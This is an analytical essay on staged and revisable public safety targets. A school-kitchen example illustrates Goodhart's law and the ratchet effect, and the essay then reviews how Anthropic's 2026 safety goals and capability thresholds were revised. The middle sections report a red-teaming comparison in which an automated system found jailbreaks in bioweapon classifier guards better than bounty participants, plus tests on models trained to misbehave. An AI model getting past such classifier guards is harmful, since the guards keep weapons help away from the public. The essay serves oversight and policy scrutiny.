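# Staged and revisable public targets for AI safety commitments

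## What a public safety target consists of

A public safety target is a published commitment to reach a stated level of safety by a stated date. Governments have used such targets for decades to reduce road deaths, and they set similar targets for greenhouse gas emissions and hospital waiting times. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, started setting public targets much later. The dated goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap are one example.

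A staged target sets dated intermediate levels on the way to its final level, and a revisable target has published rules for changing it. Both features suit an organisation that cannot yet say what level of safety is enough, because it can commit to the next step and a review date before it can defend a final number. An organisation could also use either feature to miss its target without attracting notice.

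### The parts, in a school kitchen

Suppose a school kitchen serves 400 lunches a day on 190 days a year. The outcome the school wants is that its food makes no child ill. This outcome is nearly useless as a measure, because a kitchen of this size may go years without a confirmed case, and when half a class is sick in February, nobody can easily tell whether lunch was the cause. So the school's governors, the volunteers who oversee it, choose a proxy measure, a quantity they can count in place of an outcome that is too rare or too slow to observe. Their proxy is the share of unannounced checks that find the food at a safe temperature. This becomes their headline measure, the published number by which they will judge success.

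They also track absences for stomach illness, fridge faults and hours of staff training. These supporting measures help explain the headline measure, check it or give early warning about it, but they do not determine success. If the pass rate and stomach absences both rise, the governors have a reason to distrust the pass rate.

Last autumn 80 checks in 100 passed, which is the baseline. The stages are 90 by next July, 95 a year later and 98 the year after that. Later results can be compared with the baseline only if the method of checking stays the same. The number of checks also matters more than people tend to expect. Over 100 checks, a kitchen whose true pass rate is 90 per cent will typically score about three points above or below 90 by chance. A result of 87 could therefore be a real failure or just chance, and the governors should decide beforehand how they will interpret it.

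They also schedule a review for the second July, when they may change the target. Their revision rule sets out who may change it (the full board), on what grounds (new evidence about what makes children ill, or a change in how inspectors take temperatures) and with what explanation (written reasons, published beside the old figure). Finally, the governors ask the local council's food inspector to judge whether the kitchen reached 90, while they decide whether 95 is still the right figure for next year. They separate these jobs because a group that held both could excuse any miss by revising the target.

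### Dated goals, if-then commitments and risk thresholds

People use "goal" and "target" loosely. Hilson's legal study of climate targets, *Hitting the target?* (2020), ranks the terms by how specific they are. Goals and aims are the most abstract, objectives are more concrete steps, and targets are the most specific, usually with a number and mostly with a date. "98 checks in 100 within three years" is a target in this sense. AI developers often call such a target a goal, so "dated goal" is a safe name for it.

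Two other kinds of promise look similar but work differently. An if-then commitment is a promise to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, when a stated condition arises. For example, the kitchen might promise to throw away the contents of any fridge that stays above 8°C for four hours. This commitment has no date, and the kitchen may go a whole year without having to act on it. A risk threshold is a ceiling on the likelihood of a given harm, and it applies every day. For example, the kitchen might declare that the chance of a lunch making a child ill must stay below one in a million.

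The risk threshold is the most direct of the three and by far the hardest to check. At 76,000 lunches a year, a kitchen exactly on the limit would cause one case about every thirteen years. A kitchen would need about forty years without a case to show from its own record, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was under the limit. Industries that rely on risk thresholds mostly calculate the risk from models and data on parts instead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Nuclear regulators set similar limits.

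AI developers have mostly made if-then commitments, which they publish in safety frameworks. These are policies on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure or loss of human control. Typically the developer tests a model against a capability threshold, a level of ability that it considers too dangerous without extra protection, and adds safeguards if the model reaches it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. They could express those thresholds as capabilities, as estimates of risk or in other ways. When Koessler and colleagues surveyed the field in June 2024, the companies that had set thresholds had set them in capabilities, and none appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity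 of harm it would accept. Part of the reason is that such risks are hard to estimate. These catastrophes have not happened, so there is no long accident record to draw on, and a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for engineers to break it into parts and add up the failure rates. The other part is that setting a limit requires value judgments about how to weigh benefits against harms, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do about uncertainty in all of these. A company has little standing to make those judgments alone for the people who bear the risk, so Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate source of such limits. They add that a hard limit would give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

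They advised using risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. That seems sensible, but a developer could keep every if-then commitment it has made without anyone knowing whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and those commitments don't require it to be safer next year than this year. A dated goal does require it to improve, and the developer can set one without claiming that the end point is safe enough.

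### What makes a goal worth adopting

In 2005 the philosophers Edvardsson and Hansson proposed four properties for judging whether a goal is rational, meaning that adopting it helps to achieve it. A goal should be precise enough that people know what they are aiming at, and evaluable, so that they can tell how far they have got. It should also be approachable, meaning that they can at least get closer to it, and it should motivate them. Precision and evaluability concern what the people pursuing the goal can know, approachability concerns what they can do, and motivation concerns what they want to do. Goals have these properties to different degrees, and some succeed mostly by guiding action, others by making people want to act.

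These properties conflict with each other. With a target of "98 checks in 100", the cook knows exactly what to do on Monday, but the target is unlikely to motivate anybody. "No child ever falls ill from our food" might motivate the whole staff, but it doesn't help them choose between a new fridge and a training day, and the kitchen will probably never fully achieve it. *Utopian Goals* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2008) examines this conflict. Governments adopt goals they cannot attain, such as Sweden's Vision Zero for road traffic, despite the usual view that people should not. The paper considers four objections to the practice and cautiously defends it. Requiring a goal to be approachable rather than attainable leaves room for such goals, because a kitchen can get steadily nearer to zero cases without ever being sure of reaching zero. In practice, an organisation can use the outcome to motivate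 staff and the headline measure to guide their work, but it then has to worry that the measure will stop tracking the outcome.

*Performance Targets, Effort and Risk-Taking* (Rablen, 2010) starts from growing evidence that targets change how hard people work and how much risk they take, even when nobody pays them for success. The effect on risk-taking is a problem for safety targets. A kitchen at 89 in late June, with 90 due in July, has a reason to gamble. If the cook is certain to reach a level, or certain to miss it, trying a little harder changes nothing, which is a good argument for setting stages within reach.

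### The choices behind a target

Hilson classifies climate targets first by what they aim at. Temperature targets, such as the Paris Agreement's "well below 2°C", are at the top. Below them are mitigation targets and adaptation targets. Mitigation targets are either direct (a cut in emissions) or indirect (more of an activity that lowers emissions, such as renewable power). Adaptation targets concern living with the warming that does occur. When he wrote, the EU's 2030 package combined a direct target of cutting emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels with indirect targets of at least a 32 per cent share for renewables and a 32.5 per cent gain in energy efficiency. As in the kitchen example, the top target is an outcome and the ones below it are more tractable quantities.

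He warns against setting indirect targets too far ahead, because they can lock a country into a mix of technologies that turns out to be poor. The same probably applies to AI safety, where a ten-year target for using one particular safeguard would be a bet on that safeguard.

His second classification covers the choices anyone writing a target has to make, whatever the target aims at. The climate examples below are his and describe the situation in early 2020.

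| Choice | Climate example | The same choice in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive or partial | Britain left international aviation and shipping out of its target | Whether checks cover the breakfast club as well as lunch |
| Net or absolute | Britain subtracts removals by forests and purchased credits | Whether extra passes at one counter can offset failures at another |
| Past baseline, projected baseline, fixed level or intensity | The EU measured from 1990; Mexico from projected emissions; Argentina set a ceiling of 483 million tonnes; China used carbon dioxide per unit of GDP | Ten points above last autumn; ten above the rate expected without new fridges; 98 in 100; failures per thousand lunches |
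| Binding or non-binding | Britain's 2050 target was in an Act of Parliament; the EU's was still only policy | A clause in the caterer's contract, or a notice on the wall |
| Short term or long term | Germany set annual budgets to 2030; Britain's end date was 2050 | This July, or three years from now |
| Ambitious or unambitious | Norway aimed at net zero by 2030, France by 2050 | 98 in 100, or 85 |

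Changes to several of these choices can weaken a target without changing its headline number. If the governors quietly drop the breakfast club from the checks, the target on the notice is still "98 in 100", but it is easier to reach. A revision rule that covers only the number therefore misses much of what can change.

Hilson's discussion of time is the most useful part for staged targets. A distant date lets a government be both ambitious and realistic, and gives industry the certainty it needs to invest. It also encourages backloading, which means leaving the effort until the deadline is close, when the people who made the promise have usually left office. Interim stages are the standard remedy, but they can be too frequent. Germany's 2019 climate law set binding annual emissions budgets for each sector, and a ministry whose sector missed its budget had three months to issue a corrective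 programme. While the law was in draft, Andreas Lämmel, an MP from a governing party, objected that a ministry about to introduce a major policy the next year could still trigger emergency measures because it had missed the previous year's budget. His objection was reasonable, although a legislator who wanted to avoid any pressure before 2030 would also have raised it.

### How targets fail

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down once the authorities use them as instruments of control. Before the governors published anything, the pass rate was a fair guide to hygiene, because kitchens that kept food cold tended to be careful about everything else. Once the pass rate is the target, staff can raise it in other ways, such as learning the inspector's habits or hiding a tray that might fail.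 This is gaming, which means improving the measured number while leaving what it stands for the same or worse. The relationship can also fail without dishonesty. An honest cook who turns every fridge down two degrees will raise the pass rate but do nothing about raw chicken on the salad board.

The salad board also illustrates a problem that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in 1991. When people divide their effort between several tasks and an employer can measure only some of them, stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest. Suppose the kitchen staff divide ten hours a week between temperature control and cleaning, and each activity gives diminishing returns, so that one hour a week prevents one case of illness per decade, four hours prevent two, and nine hours prevent three. With five hours on each, they prevent about 4.5 cases. If the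 temperature target leads them to spend nine hours on temperature control and one on cleaning, they prevent only four, so more children fall ill even though the headline measure is at its best. Inspectors could start to measure cleaning, or the governors could set a minimum standard for it. Where neither is possible, Holmström and Milgrom's result implies that the best reward for the measured task may be a weak one or none at all.

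Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* describes how the ratchet effect worked in Soviet planning. A factory that met or beat its target received a higher one for the following years, so its manager had less reason to do well in the present. Weitzman's *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980) is the classic treatment.

A simple model gives the size of the effect. Suppose the governors pay £60 into the kitchen's equipment fund for every point the year's pass rate is above the target, and take £60 out for every point below it. Each year they move the target a fraction L of the way from the last target to the last result. The kitchen discounts future money at a rate r per year.

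Let L be 0.5 and r be 0.1. One extra point this year earns £60. It also raises next year's target by half a point, the target after that by a quarter, then by an eighth, because each revision removes half of what remains. If the kitchen's later results stay as they would have been, it loses £30, then £15, then £7.50, and so on. Discounted at 10 per cent, those losses are worth £27.27, £12.40, £5.63 and a dwindling tail, £50 in all. Of the £60, the kitchen has really gained £10, one sixth of the original incentive. In general the losses per pound of reward are

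L/(1+r) + L(1−L)/(1+r)² + L(1−L)²/(1+r)³ + … = L/(r+L),

which leaves 1 − L/(r+L) = r/(r+L) of the incentive.

This conclusion depends on several assumptions. The reward is proportional to the result, the kitchen knows the rule and trusts the governors to keep to it, the arrangement has no end date, and the measure has no ceiling (a pass rate has one, at 100). The target also falls after poor results as well as rising after good ones. If it could only rise, a kitchen that had been exactly meeting the target and beat it once by one point would gain £60 but lose £30 every year thereafter, a loss worth £300 today, so it would do best never to beat the target.

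How much of the incentive survives depends heavily on how often the governors revise the target. If they revise it only every five years, by half of the average over-performance across the period, a kitchen that sustains an extra point for all five years keeps about 55 per cent of the incentive. If they revise it every month, again by half of the over-performance, the kitchen keeps less than 2 per cent. This is a reason to schedule reviews at fairly long intervals, regardless of what they cost to hold.

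The strength of the effect outside the model is less clear. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, ran an experiment in which firms could raise output requirements or cut pay after seeing good results. They observed substantial ratchet effects, which nearly vanished when they introduced competition in the labour market. *Optimal Ratcheting in Executive Compensation* cites recent findings that firms do not fully incorporate a manager's past performance into later terms, which corresponds to an L below 1. *The Ratchet Effect*, which draws on nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, shows that the tests used in earlier research can indicate a ratchet effect where none exists. The one-sixth figure should not be applied to a developer with a public safety target, because the developer receives no £60 per point. The developer might still hold back a good result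 if it expects that result to become next year's minimum.

### The central dilemma

Although the ratchet effect is a reason to leave a target alone after good results, the governors may have chosen the wrong number or the wrong measure. Suppose that in the second year new research shows most illness in school kitchens comes from reheated rice and hardly any from fridges. If the governors cannot change their target, they will spend another year improving fridges that cause little of the illness. For this reason, Hilson argues that the law should allow a long-term climate target to be revised, but only on grounds narrow enough to exclude political whim.

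Requests to revise a target tend to come when it starts to bind. In June of the second year the kitchen is at 91, with 95 due in July, and the cook reports that the inspector's thermometers read a degree too warm. She may well be right, but she probably would not have raised it if the kitchen were at 96. If the governors refuse every request of this kind, they will sometimes enforce a bad target, but if they grant every one, the target will no longer constrain the kitchen.

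## Anthropic's dated safety goals and how they changed in 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In the second version, published in October 2024, it restated a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. This amounted to a promise to pause work on any model that became too dangerous for the available protections until those protections caught up. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced this promise with a much narrower one and added a list of dated public goals, which it allowed itself to change. It had changed several of them by October, so it has already faced the school governors' dilemma.

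### From a promise to pause to a list of goals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It reasons that if one careful developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

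Anthropic therefore separated what it expects to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two lists differ most for models that could automate AI research. For these models, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most powerful states, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic's own plan is to carry out activities such as completing ambitious security projects, monitoring its internal development work and publishing reports on risk. It can do everything in this plan without reaching the level of safety it recommends.

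Anthropic still promises to delay in two scenarios, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may resume earlier if it stops believing that it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a competitor with weak protections is close behind, which is the situation that prompted the rewrite. Both promises also require evidence about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack.

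The company has since revised the policy four times. In the April revision, it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, and this wording remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The addition clarifies that the company might pause outside the two scenarios, but it doesn't oblige the company to do anything.

The new goals partly replace the old promise. The policy requires Anthropic to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public document that sets goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (making sure that the models themselves do no harm) and government policy. Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments" but says it will publicly grade its progress on them. It wants them to act as a forcing function, a public deadline that makes departments cooperate on work they would otherwise put off, including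 work that conflicts with commercial priorities. It believes the earlier policy had this effect on its ASL-3 protections, the safeguards for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. This is plausible, but the only evidence Anthropic offers is its own experience.

### The rule for changing a goal

In the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) warns that the goals may change and that some changes may reflect a better understanding of the risks. The company adds that it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious merely because it cannot carry out that goal.

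The kitchen's revision rule specified who could change the target, for what reasons, and what explanation they had to give. Anthropic's rule addresses the reasons by naming one bad reason for weakening a goal, but it commits the company only to trying to avoid acting on it. Anthropic does rather well on explanation. It keeps a dated log of changes and an archive of old wording. It must also publish Risk Reports every three to six months, and these have to discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals the company failed to meet.

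Neither the roadmap nor the policy specifies who may change a goal. Anthropic has a stricter process for changing the policy itself. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees oversee the company's public mission. For the roadmap, the policy requires only that the board and the trustees receive a copy. No review of the goals is scheduled, so the company can reconsider one at any time, including the week before it is due. The four revisions of the policy changed none of this.

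### The goals from February to October

The roadmap began with eight goals, dated 19 February in Anthropic's archive, *Previous goals* (2026). Anthropic added two in April, when it chose its first security projects, and two more in October. The archive contains the original wording of goals that have ended and Anthropic's stated confidence in most of them. It does not include goals that are still open, so the table gives those in their October wording and leaves their confidence blank.

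| Goal | What the company undertook to do | First date | Confidence | Later changes | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" security projects | Select and begin one to three projects, with further goals for each | 1 April 2026 | High | None | Completed by 2 April |
| Secure research environment, Phase 1 (set in April) | List the components needed for extreme security, with early estimates of cost and time | 15 May 2026 | None given | New date of 30 September, set on 5 May | "Broadly achieved" |
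| Provable inference (set in April) | Build a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights | 30 September 2026 | None given | New name, "inference verification", on 19 October | Completed |
| Levelling up across the board | Achieve a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | | Two new areas on 19 October | Open |
| Internal red-teaming | Match or exceed outside participants at finding ways past the safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | None | Completed on 6 October |
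| Automated attack investigations | Investigate misuse with minimal or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | | None in the log | Open |
| Data retention | Write an internal report, then set a new goal or announce that there will be none | 1 April 2026 | High | None | Report finished on 29 March; no successor |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | Keep the public text current, check training data against it, assess models' alignment | 1 October 2026 | Moderate, but high for parts of the assessments | Later start to the 90-day limit for updates, from 10 July | Retired |
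| "Eyes on everything" | Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to analyse them | 1 January 2027 | | None in the log | Open |
| Roadmap for policymakers | Publish ambitious policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | None given | None | Completed, as of 8 July |
| Embedded evaluators (set in October) | Publish a policy proposal on outside evaluators working inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 | | None | Open |
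| Pace of AI development (set in October) | Publish a proposal, or explain why there is none | 15 January 2027 | | None | Open |

By Anthropic's account, it has completed four of the eight February goals and retired one, and the other three are not yet due. Anthropic does not call any goal missed in the log's twelve entries.

### Three changes in detail

Ten days before Phase 1 of the secure-environment project was due, Anthropic postponed the deadline by four and a half months. It said it had shifted the relevant resources to the broader "levelling up" goal, where it expected a larger safety benefit. It also said early discussions had left it sceptical that networks isolated from the outside world would be feasible within a year or two.

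In many ways, Anthropic revised this goal as it should have. It announced the change before the deadline, gave reasons, set a new date and kept the old text available. But the reason it gave is almost impossible to distinguish from the one it had promised to try to avoid. A company with too few engineers for two jobs can truthfully say either that it is unable to finish one or that it has chosen to prioritise the other. If the diverted resources really did speed up the broader security goal, Anthropic could have settled the matter by bringing that goal forward from July 2027 or adding an interim stage to it. The log records no such change.

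In October the company reported that it had drawn up the inventory and built prototype environments to test how much extreme security would reduce productivity. It had done little on physical security, which was part of the project as first described but not of Phase 1 as strictly worded. It also planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon, so the delayed work was apparently still useful. The second project, on provable inference, produced a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a given set of weights, which would help expose tampering. Anthropic then dropped the word "provable", saying that there are several ways to gain high assurance. It described this goal as achieved both "broadly" and "in full", and a reader can't tell whether the prototype proves anything in the sense the April wording required.

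The data-retention goal ended differently, with no new goal to replace it. Many of Anthropic's customers have "zero data retention", meaning that the company doesn't keep their data. Extending this to everyone would make misuse much harder to detect. In its February summary of the goal, Anthropic promised an internal analysis and new roadmap goals based on it. Under the weaker detailed text, the company had six weeks after finishing the report either to publish a new goal or to announce that it would not. It finished the report three days early and announced on 5 May that there would be no new goal. It said that a major data-retention project was under way for certain future models and that other internal processes would supply enough pressure. This met the detailed terms, although the summary had led readers to expect new goals. The report is internal, so outsiders can't tell whether its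 findings warranted a dated goal.

Anthropic's goal on Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how it wants the model to behave, changed twice. In February, Anthropic pledged to update the public text within 90 days of relevant internal updates. On 10 July, it specified that the 90 days run from the deployment, internal or external, of a model trained on the new text. Anthropic disclosed this change in the log and called it a clarification, but it can considerably lengthen the wait for the public text. Suppose Anthropic rewrites the Constitution internally on 1 January and deploys a model trained on it on 1 May. Under the February wording, read literally, it would have to publish the new text by 1 April, whereas under the July wording it would have until 30 July.

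The goal came due on 1 October, and the company retired it on 19 October. In the accompanying entry Anthropic graded the parts separately:

- It had kept the public Constitution up to date.
- Its alignment assessments measured how well models follow the Constitution, and they made use of interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.
- It had tested its assessment methods on models deliberately trained to misbehave, but less extensively than it had intended.
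- It had checked a sample of training data against the Constitution, found nothing that existing reviews were not already catching, and stopped doing this routinely. A later re-run also found nothing.

Dropping the data check is a reasonable revision, since Anthropic tried it, learned that it added little and said so. (The check may have found nothing because it was weak, and the log has no detail on how sensitive it was.) The shortfall in testing is harder to defend, because Anthropic offered no finding that further tests were unnecessary and had written in February that it needed more of them before its arguments would count as thoroughly tested. Because Anthropic retired the whole goal at once, the unfinished testing lost its deadline along with the data check. Of all the changes, this one comes closest to what the company said it would strive to avoid. The roadmap now has no dated goal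 for alignment, only a standing undertaking to keep the public Constitution current. Anthropic says it is considering which goals would work best and will publish more.

### A goal with a test attached

The most testable of the twelve goals was the one on internal red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic protects its models with classifier guards, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It also runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, or ways to get past such protections. The goal, set in February, was to develop an internal method that could find jailbreaks in the guards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the bounty participants combined. The test would be a report on whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty. The company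 was only moderately confident of success because this was a research problem.

In October, Anthropic announced the results of comparing an automated system it had built with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September. For each of eight questions and three generations of classifier, the company compared the system's result with the best human submission. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. The company declared the goal complete almost three months early.

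Chance is an unlikely explanation. The 24 pairs are not independent, since a method that beats people on a question with one classifier will probably also beat them with another. But even if we treat only the eight questions as independent, a system no better than the best human would win all eight about once in 256 attempts.

The choice of test leaves more room for doubt. The phrase "more substantial in aggregate" could refer to the severity of the worst jailbreak, the number of different jailbreaks or the range of topics they cover. Comparing the best result in each pair measures severity. If hundreds of participants had found thirty different routes past a classifier and the system had found one slightly better route, the system would have won that pair, but a defender would have learned more from the thirty. The published result also covers only biological weapons, while the goal covered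 chemical weapons too. Anthropic also set the goal, designed the comparison, scored it, declared success and removed the goal from the roadmap. An outside judge, which the kitchen has for a much less important target, would have been better. Anthropic plans to publish a fuller account, which may resolve some of these doubts.

A better attack helps Anthropic only if the company uses the findings to strengthen its defences, which the goal didn't require. Since the comparison covered three generations of classifier, Anthropic presumably knows whether the newest was harder to break than the oldest. Publishing how long the system took against each generation would have been better evidence of safety than the 23 wins. A measure like this would make a natural next goal, but on 19 October the company set no new goal for red-teaming. That avoided the ratchet effect but left it without a target to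 improve on.

### Goals that only the company can grade

The largest open goal is "levelling up across the board", for which Anthropic aims to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of key security improvements. It has a fair reason not to publish the full list, which would also reveal present gaps in its defences. But without the full list, outsiders cannot tell how many improvements it contains or how many Anthropic has completed. A strong majority might be two thirds or nine tenths, and the unfinished items might be trivial or the hardest and most important.

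In October the company added two areas, the physical security of datacentres and the security of its computing platform, because it was building more of its own infrastructure. This looks like a real extension. It also shows how a score based on an undisclosed list can mislead. If the company had achieved 26 of 40 items, its score would be 65 per cent. Adding ten items, nine of them already in place, would raise the score to 70 per cent (35 of 50) without any new work. If none of the ten were in place, it would fall to 52 per cent.

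The two goals due on 1 January 2027 have a milder form of the same problem. "Fully automated" investigations may still involve minimal human work, and the first efforts will cover possible cyber attacks on a subset of products. The "eyes on everything" goal depends on which development activities Anthropic considers critical. Anthropic could turn either goal into a proper target by publishing one figure that would be of little use to an attacker, such as the share of investigations that finish without human help or the share of training runs that the central records cover.

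The second new policy goal has the opposite defect. Anthropic will publish either a framework for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to. Anyone will be able to check this, but the company can fail only by publishing nothing.

In the roadmap, Anthropic writes that AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and that it expects to have met most of its goals by then. Two of the three remaining February goals fit that schedule, but the broad security goal may not, since it is due in July 2027. The company's list of what it expects to have in place by early 2027 still includes systematic alignment audits and other measures for upholding the Constitution, which no longer have a goal of their own.

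### Changes to the policy's thresholds

While the goals were changing, Anthropic also rewrote two of the policy's capability thresholds. Its threshold for novel weapons originally covered AI that could "significantly help" actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing to build chemical or biological weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. From 26 May, the model had to be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. A model has to be more capable to reach the new threshold, but the threshold now includes less severe weapons, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic said the revision better tracks the threat of concern.

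The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a later report in which Anthropic stated that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant actors but do not meet the new threshold. Under the February wording, that would have been at least a borderline case. Meeting the February threshold would have had modest immediate consequences, since Anthropic planned to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses and draw up policy recommendations. Still, the company approached a limit and changed its definition, and even if the new definition is better, people will reasonably ask whether it would have made the change otherwise. On 19 October the roadmap still used the older phrase, "significantly help", for the point at which the extra protections begin.

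The threshold for automated research has changed more often. In February, it was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July, the threshold was met if the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if overall progress had doubled in speed and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. The company also specified that the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace level. Anthropic argues that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

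This definition determines which models count as highly capable. Changing it therefore changes when both promises to delay apply and when a Risk Report must have outside review.

### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can check the dates and wording of the goals. Anyone who compares the two archived texts of the Constitution goal can see that the start of the 90-day limit was moved later. The log also helps explain small corrections. On 29 July the company fixed a typing error that had put the Phase 1 deadline at 15 September instead of 30 September, and without the May entry this would have looked like another delay. When a goal results in a public document, such as the Constitution or the policy framework, people can also judge the document's quality.

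Even Anthropic's record has gaps. Anthropic says it archives goals once it has completed or meaningfully modified them, but the archive has no earlier version of the "levelling up" goal, which gained two areas in October. Five of the twelve log entries are dated 19 October and cover work due or completed between 30 September and 6 October. The 8 July entry lists the policy roadmap, which was due on 1 July, as complete but doesn't include the date the company finished it.

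Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for results that stay inside the company, including the data-retention report, the security list, the prototypes and the scoring of the red-teaming test. Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review that could help. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, though not whether the outcomes were good. Outside experts can also review a Risk Report, which must cover the roadmap, but this is compulsory only if the report covers highly capable models and contains significant redactions. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review of a Risk Report, publicly or privately, and it must approve the reviewers. The Next Web reported that the Trust had not requested one.

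Such a review could keep the security list secret. A reviewer bound to confidentiality could read the list and publish only the number of completed items, with an opinion on whether the company had left the hard ones until last. Employees could also act as a check, because all full-time staff receive the unredacted roadmap and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns.

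### The Public Benefit Report

In October 2026 Anthropic also published an assessment of a much broader kind. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires a company to balance its shareholders' financial interests with benefit to the public. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) divides success into five pillars, each with a short definition:

1. The technical problems of AI safety are solved, so that developers can build and deploy powerful AI without severe, irreversible harms.
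2. Safe development is a universal practice, which industry norms sustain and regulation enforces.
3. Democracies hold the lead in AI and use it to serve the public better and promote peace.
4. AI brings unprecedented economic growth, and the prosperity allows every person to pursue a good life.
5. The benefits reach people everywhere.

None of these definitions has a number or a date. In Hilson's terms they are goals at the most abstract level, and the first resembles "no child ever falls ill from our food". That is acceptable for a statement of purpose, as long as there are more specific measures under it. Anthropic also controls only some of the outcomes. Its president, Daniela Amodei, acknowledges in her foreword to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that in some areas it will succeed only through partners and governments. She also promises to publish the report every year,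 explaining how the company defines success and giving proof of its progress.

The foreword gives quite a few figures, most of them about benefits. Staff at the World Health Organization's Africa office use Claude to produce a situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, dashboards that Claude built from clinic registers showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. The figure most relevant to safety is the more than 33,000 serious security flaws that defenders used Claude to find in widely used software. This is an impressive count of activity, but it doesn't include how many of the flaws anyone has repaired, or how many an attacker with a similar model could find. Amodei presents all of these figures as evidence of progress so far and sets no targets for them to reach by next year. They will be more informative if the company reports the same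 measures again in 2027, including any that have got worse.

Anthropic made all five assessments itself, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust adds a closing commentary. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, written as the company prepared to go public, cites experts who think its governance gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. The roadmap has yet to face that test too, since no published change so far has visibly made the company lose a customer or give up a product.

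### Iteration and reliance

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the approach behind the new policy. He favours releasing commitments early and improving them over time, and he prefers achievable goals to rigid promises. Critics, including Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, reply that people had relied on the earlier promises.

The policy's history includes good examples for Karnofsky's side. At first Anthropic repeated its main safety evaluations after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. It found that this forced teams to run frequent tests when they should have been designing better ones, so it lengthened the interval to six months. It had also promised to define the evaluations for each safety level before its models reached the level below, but dropped this promise when capabilities did not arrive in neat levels. In 2026 it found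 that its check on training data added little. A company that could not revise these promises would have had to put effort into keeping them instead of improving safety.

Those were all promises about methods, but the promise to pause was about what the company would do when safety and competition conflicted. It was valuable to other people because they expected it to hold when it became inconvenient. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of that promise, or an official who decided it made regulation less necessary, cannot easily undo that decision. Anthropic points out that it always intended the policy to be a living document. Readers could fairly take this to mean that the safeguards and thresholds would change, and still be surprised that the commitment to pause changed too.

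Much depends on whether the company would have kept the promise under pressure. If not, dropping it openly in advance was more honest and gave others time to respond. If so, the public lost a real constraint in exchange for goals that the company can retire by updating a web page. The situation had not arisen, so no evidence settles this. The critics' position seems stronger on the pause, and Karnofsky's on nearly everything else.

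Some of the disagreement is about advance notice, which would be easier to fix. Anthropic's policy allows revisions to take effect the day they are published. If the company had to give six months' notice before weakening a central promise, it could still correct its mistakes, and people who had relied on the promise would have time to act.

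## How developers revise their safety frameworks, and what the law requires

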